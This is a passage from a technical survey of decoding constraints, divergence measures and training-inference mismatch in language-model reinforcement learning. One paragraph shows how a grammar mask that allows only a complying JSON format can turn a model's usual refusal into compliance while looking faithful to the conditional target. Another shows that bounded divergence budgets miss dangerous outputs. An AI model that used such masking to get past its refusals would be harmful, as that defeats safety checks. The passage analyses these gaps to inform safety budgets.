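Ye and colleagues tested DISC on retrieval tasks in which the model had to write one of several million titles. They reported task scores but no KL. On a set of 4.6 million DBpedia entries, Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.600 for relevance with ordinary masking and 0.735 with K = 4. It scored 0.640 with K = 1, which they expected to match ordinary masking, so some of the gain may have another cause. Gains were smaller for models fine-tuned for retrieval, for example from 0.616 to 0.640 on average over eleven document-retrieval datasets.

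Other samplers spend extra computation in different ways:

- Sequential Monte Carlo, which Lew and colleagues applied to language models in 2023, extends several partial outputs in parallel. It weights each by its kept masses so far, and copies those with high weights in place of those with low ones.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) starts from a valid output and repeatedly proposes a change. It accepts or rejects each change so that, in the long run, its outputs follow the conditional target.
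- CARS, an adaptive rejection sampler, remembers which prefixes turned out to be dead ends and avoids them in later attempts.

Özgü and colleagues compared MCMC and CARS with their own method only on efficiency, and did not test sequential Monte Carlo. MCMC was 2.4 to 20 times slower per valid output than their method. CARS took 3.4 to 4.2 times as long to return its first valid output and rejected 44% to 62% of its attempts.

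#### Learning completion probabilities while decoding

Park and colleagues' 2024 method for grammar-aligned decoding, ASAp, estimates completion probabilities from its own samples. It initially sets the probability to 1 for every allowed prefix, so it samples its first output the same way as ordinary masking. Each output reveals some forbidden continuations, and ASAp lowers its estimates accordingly before sampling the next output.

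AdapTrack uses the same estimates but can also go back and change tokens it has already written. In the five-bit example, suppose it starts with 0. It then discovers that the next bit can't be 1, which halves its estimate of the completion probability after 0. The correct probability of starting with 0, according to its current estimates, falls from 1/2 to 1/3. AdapTrack therefore keeps the 0 with probability 2/3 and otherwise switches to 1. The next three steps keep it with probability 3/5, 5/9 and 9/17. The chance of starting with 0 and keeping it throughout is

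1/2 × 2/3 × 3/5 × 5/9 × 9/17 = 1/17,

so AdapTrack gets the right probability on its first attempt, without any earlier samples to learn from.

Li and colleagues compared the three decoders on Mistral-7B. In two of the tasks, taken from a program-synthesis competition, the model writes short functions on strings or on bit-vectors (fixed-length rows of bits). The table gives the KL divergence of each decoder's outputs from the raw model, based on 2,000 outputs per problem (100 for the five-bit task).

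| Task | Token masking | ASAp | AdapTrack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| String functions, 15 problems | 11.37 | 12.05 | 9.31 |
| Bit-vector functions, 15 problems | 7.13 | 7.76 | 7.04 |
| Sentence parsing, 6 problems | 19.86 | 19.85 | 16.86 |
| Five-bit strings | 23.05 | 19.87 | 19.53 |

These values include the divergence that the constraint makes unavoidable. That part is the same for all three decoders on a given problem, so the differences within a row reflect avoidable distortion. AdapTrack's divergence was 2 to 3.5 lower than masking's on three tasks and almost the same on the bit-vector functions. The estimates are rough, because treating 2,000 draws as the whole distribution makes a decoder look less varied than it is, which raises its estimated KL. This error is larger for decoders with more varied outputs.

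The correction also improved accuracy. On 419 TensorFlow functions whose valid names had gained a longer prefix, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B with greedy decoding wrote the right name 11% of the time with masking and 51% with AdapTrack. When it sampled three attempts, at least one was right 25% of the time with masking and 57% with AdapTrack. Gains on general programming problems were smaller. On HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B solved 64% with masking and 69% with AdapTrack. In the TensorFlow test, AdapTrack needed about 60% more model calls than masking. Limiting backtracking to eight tokens kept most of the benefit.

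#### Learning completion probabilities in advance

SHIM, which Özgü and colleagues proposed in August 2026, learns the completion probabilities before decoding starts. For each grammar, it draws 1,000 unconstrained outputs and labels every token by whether the finished output was valid. A small model then learns to predict this label from the candidate token, the parser state (the position in the grammar) and the lexer state (progress within the current word). The masking software already tracks both states. During decoding, SHIM adds the log of each allowed token's predicted probability to its logit. Training takes at most five minutes.

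They tested SHIM with Mistral-7B on 14 bit-vector grammars, at temperature 1 and without truncation. The table averages their results per grammar. The direction is KL(conditional target‖method), so the values are not comparable with those in the AdapTrack table.

| Method | Average KL | Seconds per output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token masking | 0.16 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, limited to 100 samples | 0.35 | 16.62 |
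| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, candidate token only | 0.13 | 2.45 |

The logistic regression matched or beat masking on 12 of the 14 grammars. It was also faster, probably because it avoids prefixes that masking can complete only with long outputs. ASAp did worse than masking, possibly because it was limited to 100 samples, though it also did worse on Li and colleagues' bit-vector problems, where it had 2,000.

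The logistic regression improved on masking for three of four SQL queries but increased the KL from 0.25 to 0.38 on the fourth, the only one that joined two tables. ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one output with the full SQL grammar, while SHIM took three to four seconds.

The way Özgü and colleagues measure KL probably makes masking look better than it is. They draw 1,000 outputs from the raw model, keep the valid ones, and renormalize both distributions over that set. This ignores any probability that a decoder puts on valid outputs missing from the sample, and token masking typically errs by putting too much probability there. In the two-token example with b = 0.99 and a tiny ε, the raw sample would contain about ten valid outputs, all XX or XY. Masking gives these two outputs equal probability, as the conditional target does, so the measured KL would be about zero, while the true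 value is 4.6 nats. As with the renormalized head earlier, the missing term is minus the log of the probability that the decoder gives to the sampled valid outputs. Reporting that probability alongside the KL would fix the problem.

### The defence of token masking

Token masking is fast. In Özgü and colleagues' bit-vector tests it took less time per output than the unconstrained model. It also needs no training, no backtracking and no repeated sampling. Every output it finishes is valid, whereas plain rejection may return nothing within a fixed number of attempts. (SHIM and AdapTrack keep this guarantee, since they choose only among tokens that the mask allows.)

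The distortion is also small when the raw model already follows the grammar. If W is at least w for every output, masking's divergence from the raw model is at most −ln w, and so is the avoidable part of that divergence. With a kept mass of at least 0.999 at each of 50 steps, this limit is 0.05 nats. In Özgü and colleagues' tests, masking's KL was below 0.1 nats on half of the grammars. Ye and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the model on valid outputs, which raises P(valid) and so reduces the distortion without changing the decoder.

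Accuracy losses under masking do not prove avoidable distortion either. Reddy and colleagues separated the effect of the prompt from that of the mask on MATH500, a set of competition problems. With a plain prompt, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 71.4% correctly. Its accuracy was 71.2% when the prompt described the JSON format, and 43.6% when the mask was also applied. Across six models, the mask lowered accuracy by between 9 and 28 percentage points.

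This shows that the mask causes the damage, but even a perfect sampler from the conditional target might not repair it. In the paper's worked example, the JSON object's only field is the final answer, so the conditional target has no room to work through the problem either. The grammar allows just one continuation at the opening brace and the field name, so masking and conditioning agree there, and the very low kept mass contributes only to the divergence between the conditional target and the unconstrained model. A free draft, as described earlier, can reduce that divergence, but correcting for completion probabilities cannot.

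Measuring against the conditional target can also hide a loss of safety. Suppose a model answers a dangerous request with a refusal in plain prose 99.9% of the time, and with a JSON object that complies 0.1% of the time. If the grammar accepts only the JSON object, the conditional target complies every time. A deployed system that does the same has zero divergence from the conditional target. The change shows up only in the conditional target's divergence from the original model, which is −ln 0.001, or 6.9 nats. Anyone who sets a divergence budget relative to the conditional target therefore needs either a separate limit on this second divergence or a grammar that includes a valid way to refuse.

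If people came to trust the base model while it ran with a mask, the argument from testing also favours masking, because nobody saw outputs from the conditional target. If they tested the raw model, the argument favours the conditional target, because it makes no output more than 1/P(valid) times as likely as in those tests. Masking made YX a million times as likely in the two-token example.

### The conditional target as a training reference

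*GrammarRL* measures the KL of its masked policy from a frozen base, and the decomposition shows what happens in such a setup if the base stays unmasked. The trained policy R produces only valid outputs, so

KL(R‖raw base) = KL(R‖conditional target) − ln P(valid).

P(valid) is a property of the frozen base, so for a given prompt it stays constant during training. Penalizing divergence from the raw base therefore gives the same gradient as penalizing divergence from the conditional target. The trainer gets the effect of the conditional target without computing any completion probabilities, provided that it uses the policy's masked probabilities and the base's raw ones.

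Masking the reference as well changes what the policy learns. Writing W for the product of the base's kept masses,

KL(R‖raw base) = KL(R‖masked base) + average under R of (−ln W).

The last term penalizes the policy for entering prefixes that the base would rarely complete into a valid string. Using a masked reference removes this term. If every valid string in the five-bit example earned the same reward, a penalty from the raw base would lead the policy to write 00000 one time in 17, compared with half the time for a penalty from the masked base.

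## Keeping the reference and changing the divergence

Choosing among the raw, sampled and conditional distributions changes the reference but keeps KL or max-divergence as the measure. The alternative is to keep a truncated reference and use a divergence that stays finite.

The case for switching to another divergence starts from the infinite score on KL(human text‖generator), which Pimentel and colleagues consider too harsh. A program that always prints the same sentence gets the same infinite score as a good nucleus sampler, although any reader could tell them apart.

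### Total variation, Jensen-Shannon and skewed KL

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|.

Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of outputs, so it lies between 0 and 1. For the four-token base and its top-2 version, the difference is largest for the set containing C and D, which has probability 0.20 under the base and 0 under the top-2 version. TV is therefore 0.20. For any truncation, TV is 1 − Z, where Z is the probability the base gives to the tokens that are kept.

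The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence compares each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

Neither P nor Q can be more than twice M, so JS is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. *Sparse Text Generation* (Martins, Marinho and Martins, 2020) interprets JS as the information a word gives about a fair coin toss that determined whether it was drawn from P or Q. That information can't exceed one bit, or ln 2 nats. In the example, M is (0.5625, 0.3375, 0.075, 0.025), the two KL terms are 0.044 and 0.105, and JS is 0.075 nats.

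Skewed KL keeps the asymmetry of KL and mixes a little of P into Q:

skew(P‖Q) = KL(P‖αQ + (1 − α)P).

The log ratio can't exceed −ln(1 − α). Lee's *Measures of Distributional Similarity* introduced this measure to compare nouns by the verbs that take them as objects in newswire text. Many noun-verb pairs had a count of zero only because the data were sparse, which left KL undefined. With α = 0.99, the skewed version did better than the seven other measures in the test, including JS.

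The table gives each measure for the raw distribution against two of its truncated versions.

| Measure | Top-2 | Greedy | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL(raw‖truncated) | infinite | infinite | none |
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.075 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Skewed KL, α = 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 2.3 |
| Skewed KL, α = 0.99 | 0.74 | 1.96 | 4.6 |
| Skewed KL, α = 0.999 | 1.20 | 3.11 | 6.9 |

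All the finite measures rank greedy decoding as further from the raw model than top-2 is. They also handle the two nearly identical models whose nuclei differed by one token, where KL was infinite in one direction. TV between those truncated models is 0.05 and JS is 0.018 nats. But the skewed values depend heavily on α, and the example gives no basis for choosing it. Lee had reason to smooth zeros that were accidents of a small sample, but that reason doesn't apply to zeros that a decoder produces by design.

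### Measures built for truncated generators

Martins and colleagues observed that researchers got round infinite perplexity scores by generating text with truncation and then reporting the perplexity of the full model, which says nothing about the truncation. Their ε-perplexity adds a small ε to every token's probability and renormalizes:

q_ε(v) = (q(v) + ε)/(1 + εM), where M is the vocabulary size.

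ε-perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln q_ε over the words of a human text. If the human text follows the raw probabilities of the example, the raw model's perplexity is 3.1, and the ε-perplexity of top-2 is 6.8 for ε = 0.001 and 4.4 for ε = 0.01. Martins and colleagues choose the ε that gives the lowest score, which here is about 0.16 and lowers the ε-perplexity of top-2 to 3.2. But at that ε the smoothed distribution gives C and D about 0.10 each, so smoothing has restored nearly all the probability that top-2 removed. Martins and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that ε-perplexity evaluates a modified version of the truncated distribution.

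They also proposed a score that needs no smoothing, q(x) + ½ Σ q(v)(1 − q(v)), where x is the word in the human text. It lies between 0 and 1, and under greedy decoding it is the share of words the model predicts correctly.

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, took the mixing idea further. They mix the human distribution P and the generator's distribution Q in every proportion,

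R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ between 0 and 1.

KL(Q‖R_λ) is large if the generator produces text that people wouldn't write, and KL(P‖R_λ) is large if people write text that the generator can't produce. Each λ gives a point with coordinates exp(−c × KL(Q‖R_λ)) and exp(−c × KL(P‖R_λ)), where c is a scaling constant. MAUVE is the area under the resulting curve and equals 1 only if P and Q are identical. At λ = ½, the average of the two KL terms is JS.

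Nobody knows P, and the set of possible texts is too large to sum over. So Pillutla and colleagues sample texts from both distributions, turn each text into a vector with a language model such as GPT-2, group the vectors into clusters, and compare how often texts from each distribution fall in each cluster.

Pimentel and colleagues found that this clustering explains MAUVE's success better than the curve does. They compared eight systems, four sizes of GPT-2 with two decoders each, and every divergence they tried agreed better with human judgements when they computed it over clusters. They added one to every cluster count, so no KL was infinite. JS and KL(generator‖human) over clusters did slightly better than MAUVE's own divergence, but eight related systems are a small sample for such fine distinctions. A second result is more convincing. When they deleted every "a", "an" and "the" from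 human articles, the scores barely changed, and by the cluster measures, the damaged text was closer to human writing than GPT-2 XL's output was.

### Current practice

MAUVE is still in use in 2026, notably in research on diffusion language models, which fill in a whole text over several steps instead of generating it from left to right. *ELF* (2026) reports MAUVE as a complement to its two main metrics, entropy and generative perplexity. Generative perplexity scores the generated text under a separate, untruncated model, so it is always finite. Lower is better, and truncation also improves the score. In the four-token example, scored under the raw model, raw samples get 3.1, top-2 samples 2.4 and greedy samples 2.0. Entropy is needed to show that greedy decoding got its score by producing the same token every time.

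The metrics can also disagree. *CaRE Compute-aware Remasking Evaluation Protocol for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares strategies for erasing and rewriting tokens during generation. At 128 steps, with a single random seed, rewriting nothing gave the best perplexity, 7.6, while a strategy with a perplexity of 16.2 had the best MAUVE. The choice of embedding model also matters. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) notes that several popular embedding models read only the first 75 to 256 tokens of a text, and that weaker ones can inflate the score.

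*DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) returns to likelihood, but computes it under the sampler that generates the text. Many diffusion samplers use a fixed rule to decide which position to fill next. DUEL replays that rule on a human text and adds up the log-probabilities of the true tokens. A language model judge could decide 14 comparisons between samplers. DUEL agreed with the judge on all 14, MAUVE on 12 and generative perplexity on 8. The method works because the samplers draw each token from the network's full distribution. If they also truncated it, one excluded token in the human text would make the likelihood zero again.

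In reinforcement learning, total variation has a newer use. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm, limits each update by the ratio of a sampled token's new probability to its old one, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, treat |ratio − 1| as a noisy one-sample estimate of total variation, because

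TV(old, new) = ½ × the average under the old policy of |ratio − 1|.

PPO blocks an update that raises a token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001, because the ratio is 100, although very little probability has moved. It allows a drop from 0.99 to 0.80, where the ratio is 0.81, although the token has lost 0.19. Qi and colleagues instead limit a direct estimate of TV or KL. Their limit keeps each policy near the one that generated its training data, so it doesn't replace a budget measured from a fixed base. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes their method for applying the same threshold at every position.

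*Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) prefers Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence to KL because JS stays numerically stable as the old policy's probability approaches zero.

Truncation can still distort a bounded measure, because the formula above assumes that the old policy can produce everything the new one can. If the top-2 sampler generates the data and the trainer scores the same weights without truncation, the ratio is 0.8 for both A and B, and the formula gives 0.10 when the true TV is 0.20. For any truncation of an unchanged model, the formula gives exactly half the true TV, because the samples never include tokens outside the kept set.

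### Mixing the raw distribution into the reference

Bounded measures give up the worst-case reading of max-divergence. A developer can keep that reading and still avoid infinity by mixing a share ε of the raw distribution P into the truncated reference Q:

Q_ε(y) = (1 − ε) × Q(y) + ε × P(y).

Since Q_ε(y) is at least ε × P(y), any system R satisfies

D∞(R‖Q_ε) ≤ D∞(R‖P) + ln(1/ε).

The mixture also costs little for a system that stays within the kept set. Q_ε(y) is at least (1 − ε) × Q(y), so the max-divergence from Q_ε exceeds that from Q by at most −ln(1 − ε), or 0.01 nats for ε = 0.01. (Skewed KL mixes in the distribution under test, so its reference changes from system to system. Here the reference is fixed.)

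The system in the table is the earlier one, with probabilities 0.60, 0.38, 0.02 and 0. Its divergence from the top-2 distribution is infinite, but its max-divergence from the raw base is 0.24 nats.

| ε | KL from the mixture | Max-divergence from the mixture | Bound on max-divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.29 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.034 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.079 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
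| 0 | infinite | infinite | none |

With a max-divergence budget of 3 nats, the system passes at ε = 0.01 and fails at 0.001, so the developer has to fix ε in advance and justify the choice. For example, ε = 0.01 could be justified if 1% of the responses that people saw came from the raw model and the rest from the truncated one, because the mixture would then be exactly the distribution they came to trust.

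That reason applies to mixing whole outputs, which means choosing between the raw and truncated models once per response. Mixing at every token is easier to program but gives a different distribution. Each token can then add ln(1/ε), so the bound over L tokens rises to D∞(R‖P) + L × ln(1/ε). Hewitt and colleagues describe the raw model as a per-token mixture like this, with a smoothing term in place of P.

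The gap between the two references can be large in either direction. The table uses ε = 0.01, responses of exactly 100 tokens, and top-2 truncation of the example. It gives the log ratio of one response's probability under the system to its probability under the reference.

| System and response | Mixed at every token | Mixed over whole outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw model; 20 of the 100 tokens are C or D | 74 | 4.6 |
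| Top-2, but writes C 1% of the time; one C in the response | 1.1 | 23 |

With per-token mixing, each excluded token adds 4.6 nats, so ordinary raw text becomes extremely unlikely. Whole-output mixing adds 4.6 nats only once, because the raw component can produce the entire response. The second system reverses the comparison. Only the raw component can produce its C, but the raw model rarely writes the other 99 tokens using only A and B, so whole-output mixing adds another 21 nats for them. The divergence therefore stays small under per-token mixing when otherwise typical text contains an isolated excluded token, and under whole-output mixing when the response resembles raw text throughout.

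### Smooth max-divergence

The other repair ignores outputs up to a total probability δ. It comes from differential privacy, the study of how much a randomized program's output reveals about any one person's data. Nuradha, George and Hirche (2026), in *Information Contraction under (ε,δ)-Differentially Private Mechanisms*, define smooth max-divergence as

D∞^δ(P‖Q) = ln max (P(S) − δ)/Q(S), over all sets S of outputs with P(S) ≥ δ.

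To compute it, find the smallest factor λ for which

Σ max(0, P(y) − λ × Q(y)) ≤ δ,

and take its logarithm. The sum is the probability by which P exceeds λ times Q, and at λ = 1 it is the total variation. *Smoothed Differential Privacy* (2021) gives an equivalent reading: the smooth value is within a budget exactly when some distribution within total variation δ of P meets the budget under plain max-divergence.

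For the system (0.60, 0.38, 0.02, 0) and the top-2 reference, the value is infinite for every δ below 0.02, because the system produces C with probability 0.02 and the reference never does. At δ = 0.02 it drops to ln(0.38/0.375), or 0.013 nats, and at 0.025 it reaches zero. Mixing changes the result gradually as ε falls, whereas here a tiny change in δ can decide between infinity and almost nothing. (Definitions also differ. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) doesn't subtract δ from P(S), and it calls the value undefined, not infinite, when P gives more than δ to outputs that Q can't produce.)

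The δ needed for a finite divergence also depends on whether the divergence is computed per token or over whole outputs. If a nucleus removes 1% of the raw probability at every step, δ = 0.01 makes the raw model's divergence from it finite at each step. But 99.996% of the raw model's 1,000-token responses contain at least one excluded token, so the whole-output divergence is infinite for any δ below 0.99996. Even ignoring δ = 0.001 at each step can amount to ignoring 63% of 1,000-token responses.

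A smooth budget also implies very little about the plain one. Nuradha and colleagues show that

D∞(P‖Q) ≤ ln(exp(D∞^δ(P‖Q)) + δ/Q_min),

where Q_min is the smallest probability under the reference. A truncated reference has Q_min = 0, so there is no bound. For a raw reference with a logit range of 30 and 50,000 tokens, Q_min could be as low as 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. The bound for δ = 0.001 is then about 34 nats for a single token.

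### Saturation and dangerous tokens

Bounded measures stop distinguishing systems whose values are close to the bound. Over 1,000 tokens, the total variation from the raw model is 0.99996 for a decoder that removes 1% of the raw probability per step, and 1 to more than twenty decimal places for one that removes 5%. JS is practically ln 2 for both. KL still separates them, because the divergences of the sampled distribution from the raw one are 10 and 51 nats. MAUVE can have the same problem when scores are close to 0. In *End-to-End Guarantees for Masked Diffusion Models under Conditional Mixing* (2026), one decoding order scores at most 0.013 at any number of steps, so its scores are of little use for comparing settings.

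A more serious objection from critics, for safety purposes, is that total variation can be the same for a harmless new output and a dangerous one. Suppose C begins a harmless paraphrase, D begins instructions for a weapon, and the trusted base, sampled with top-2, produces neither. One new system writes C 2% of the time, and another writes D 2% of the time. Both have a total variation of 0.025 from the reference, so a limit of 0.05 accepts both. KL divergence from the reference doesn't distinguish them either, but it is infinite for both, so any finite budget rejects them. The mixed reference with ε = 0.01 gives the system that writes D a higher max-divergence, 3.7 nats against 2.6, but only because D is rarer under the raw model, so the order would be wrong if C were the dangerous token.

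Hewitt and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a version of total variation with two weights. One applies to probability that truncation removes from good continuations, and the other to probability on words that should never appear. An evaluator can make the second error count for much more than the first. But every unwanted word gets the same weight, so separating C from D would require a judgement about harm that can't be derived from the probabilities.

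Defenders of bounded measures can accept all this and reply that the measures were made for comparing the typical output of text generators, where a word that appears once in a million shouldn't decide the ranking. Pimentel and colleagues therefore judge a measure by how well it agrees with human ratings of quality. But a developer who sets a divergence budget needs a limit that holds even for the least typical outputs, and agreement with human ratings doesn't show that a measure provides one.

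## What training runs show about the choice of reference

Few training runs directly test whether the choice of reference changes what a model learns. One developer has used two different references while building a single model, and other researchers have varied the truncation.

### Two references in one training pipeline

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 501.3 billion parameters. A router sends each token through a few of the model's many subnetworks, called experts, so only 23.4 billion parameters are active for each token. Reflection AI trained one version mainly on software, mathematics and tool use, and another on helpfulness and safety. It then merged the two by distillation, training a student model to match the output distributions of these two teachers.

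Reflection AI sampled at temperature 1 with a top-p of 0.99 during reinforcement learning, because a long response gives the model many chances to draw an improbable token, which can derail the reasoning or break a tool call. The trainer used mask replay, following DeepSeek.

The median KL divergence between the sampling and training policies was 0.00022 nats per token. Right after a restart, when both policies had the same weights, it was 0.000087. Most of the difference is probably because sampled tokens were on average five versions behind the trainer. If the trainer had ignored the truncation, truncation alone could have added up to −ln 0.99, or 0.01 nats per token, about 46 times the median. But both figures compare only probabilities inside the recorded nucleus, so they would stay small even if the policy moved a lot of probability outside it.

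In distillation, the student again generated text with a nucleus of 0.99, but the trainer masked neither model and computed KL(student‖teacher) over the whole vocabulary at each position. Reflection AI says it avoided masking because masking would change the distributions that training is supposed to match, and because a truncated teacher could give zero probability to a token that the student can produce, which would make the divergence infinite.

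In the table, the teacher is the four-token base, and the student has almost stopped using C and D.

| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher, raw | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Student, raw | 0.62 | 0.372 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Student, nucleus of 0.99 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher, masked to the student's nucleus | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |

The masked distributions are identical, so a masked loss would be zero and the student would never learn to use C or D at this position. Over the full vocabulary, the divergence is 0.19 nats, and its gradient raises the logits of both tokens. The gradient is small at first because this direction of KL weights each token by the student's probability, which is small for C and D. Truncating the teacher to a nucleus of 0.9 would remove D and make the divergence infinite.

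Reinforcement learning uses the old policy's probabilities to correct for how the data was sampled. If the student in the table generated the batch, it drew A with probability 0.625, so the trainer has to divide by 0.625. The rewards provide no direct information about C or D at this position because the sampler never drew them. A teacher, by contrast, supplies a target for every token, including those the student didn't sample, and a mask would discard that information.

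The two stages also need probabilities from different versions of the model. An importance ratio requires probabilities from the version that generated the text. The distillation loss uses the current version's probabilities, because the loss should fall to zero once the current student matches the teacher. Like any full-vocabulary sum, this loss still depends on the decoder, because the text is sampled with truncation from a slightly older version of the student.

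The full-vocabulary loss was more practical to compute than the memory figures given earlier suggest. Reflection AI sent the teacher's internal states to the trainer instead of its full distributions, and processed the text in blocks. Computing the loss then took about as long as estimating it from sampled tokens.

The merged student roughly matched its teachers. On software benchmarks, it scored 40.2 to the teacher's 43.4 on DeepSWE and 67.1 to the teacher's 62.2 on SWE-Bench Pro. This shows that full-vocabulary distillation works with truncated student text. A masked loss might have done just as well, since Reflection AI's account of the two stages includes no comparable run with the other reference. Its argument for using both references is mathematically sound, but no measured gain supports it.

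### Numerical differences between engines

Mask replay gives the sampler and the trainer the same support, but they can still disagree about the probabilities within it. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, treat top-p sampling as a problem to solve in the software, by having the sampler report the distribution it actually drew from. They then split the remaining log ratio exactly in two, by evaluating the sampler's weights on the trainer's software. For a sampler that truncates and a trainer that doesn't, the kept mass Z adds a third term:

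ln(p_new/q) = ln(p_new/p_old) + ln(p_old/p_engine) + ln Z.

Here q is the truncated distribution the engine samples from, p_engine is the engine's distribution before truncation, and p_old is the trainer's distribution at the same weights. The terms represent policy updates, numerical differences and truncation. The truncation term is never positive, and the engine can compute it exactly. The numerical term can have either sign and has no simple formula.

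The numerical term can ruin a run by itself. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* compares vLLM with VeXact, an engine whose log-probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. In one pair of runs, the researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on mathematics with a single update per batch, so no policy lag could build up. With vLLM, the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280. With VeXact, it reached 0.534. The runs differed only in the engine, so truncation can't explain the gap in scores.

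A low average KL didn't guarantee stable training either. In a second experiment, on Qwen3-1.7B, the trainer recomputed the old probabilities. The training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while the K1 and K3 estimates stayed close to those of the stable VeXact run. Using the engine's probabilities instead avoided a complete collapse, but the reward still dropped to about 0.4.

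Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give a theoretical reason not to rely on averages. Their limits on the error of a policy update depend on the largest divergence at any prefix, and no function of the average can bound that maximum. A prefix with a divergence of 1 nat adds almost nothing to the average if the sampler rarely reaches it. The same caution applies to Beam's median. Li, Liu and colleagues propose discarding any response in which the divergence at any token position exceeds a threshold, but the resulting guarantees can still be weak. In their example of a 4,096-token response with a KL of at most 0.0001 nats at each position and 0.01 nats in total, the classical limit on the error is 1,677 and their best limit is 8.2, although the reward can't exceed 1.

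*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* explains which tokens the numerical differences affect most. If p is the trainer's probability for a token and the trainer's odds for it are e^ε times the engine's, the ratio of the two probabilities is

p_old/p_engine = p + (1 − p) × e^ε.

The researchers found that the spread of ε barely depends on p. If the trainer's odds are twice the engine's, the ratio of their probabilities is 1.01 for a token with probability 0.99 and 1.99 for one with probability 0.01. In mixture-of-experts models, the trainer and the engine sometimes send a token to different experts, which makes extreme values of ε much more common. Reflection AI reduced this problem by replaying the choice of experts as well as the nucleus, and by running sensitive parts of the model in higher precision.

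The right correction depends on the source of the mismatch. Li, Zhou and Lan trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on a number puzzle, without truncation. One sampler ran the current weights in 8-bit precision, and another used the initial weights throughout. The table gives the final KL from ordinary on-policy training, divided by the KL between two independent on-policy runs, and then test accuracy.

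| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Outdated sampler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12.7; 26.4% | 345; 0.2% |
| Importance sampling | 0.74; 43.2% | 4.5; 20.9% |
| Score centering | 0.80; 46.5% | 31.7; 12.2% |
| Both | 1.1; 46.0% | 2.1; 32.0% |

On-policy training reached 46.5%. With three runs per setting and 64 test puzzles, differences of a few points mean little, but the reversal between the two samplers is large. Score centering handles numerical error well but outdated weights poorly.

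Score centering takes the gradient of ln p(v) for each sampled token and subtracts the average of that gradient under the sampler. For an unchanged policy sampled with truncation, this average is ∇ ln Z, the same term that mask replay removes. Centering could therefore correct the bias at that position without a stored mask, provided the engine reports the truncated probabilities. Once the policy changes, the two methods differ, because replay averages over the new policy's renormalized probabilities while centering still uses the old sampler's.

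### Removing the tail from the objective

If the two engines disagree on rare tokens, a trainer could exclude those tokens. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a very mild form of min-p, which keeps every token at each step with at least e^−13, or about 2.3 millionths, of the most probable token's probability. The sampling engine draws from this set and the trainer renormalizes over its own version of it, so training optimizes the truncated distribution as well as drawing its data from it.

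Tests of the pruning method used Qwen3-14B-Base, mathematics problems and responses of up to 16,384 tokens. The model was trained with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response with others to the same prompt. The baselines were RLOO without correction, truncated importance sampling, which caps large ratios, and masked importance sampling, which discards data with extreme ratios. The KL between the engines rose sharply early in the uncorrected run but stayed stable with pruning. Pruning combined with masked importance sampling gave the best score on AIME 2025, 26.55% above the uncorrected run's peak.

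That figure combines the effects of two methods. Measuring the benefit of pruning requires comparing the combination with masked importance sampling alone, which the paper shows only as curves. It reports no repeated runs. The experiment is good evidence that pruning can prevent a collapse in this setup, but weaker evidence of how much pruning adds to other corrections.

The theory also gives only loose support for pruning. Li, Xu and colleagues show that if each logit is off by at most e, the log-probability of a token with probability p is off by at most about 2e × (1 − p). This limit approaches zero for near-certain tokens, but it already reaches 90% of its maximum at a probability of 0.1 and varies little among tokens rarer than that. They also show that a sampled rare token tends to be one whose probability the engine has overestimated, but this applies to a token with probability 0.01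 nearly as much as to one with probability 0.000001. Neither result explains the threshold of e^−13, which they chose because it worked well in their experiments.

Recomputing the set on each side brings back the problem of separate truncation. If the engine draws a token outside the trainer's set, the ratio is zero or close to it. The program then discards the whole response, because it rejects any response with a ratio below 0.0001, as all the baselines did too. If the trainer's set contains a token that the engine's set excludes, the engine never draws it, so the importance-sampling estimate isn't exactly unbiased. The effect on the gradient should be small, because tokens this close to the threshold have very little probability.

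Pruning changes the objective very little when the kept mass is close to 1, and Li, Xu and colleagues report that it is in nearly all contexts. They prove that expected reward changes by at most the maximum reward times the number of tokens times the largest probability mass pruned at any step. With 16,384 tokens and a maximum reward of 1, this bound is informative only if pruning never removes more than 0.00006 of the probability mass at any step.

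### Varying truncation during training

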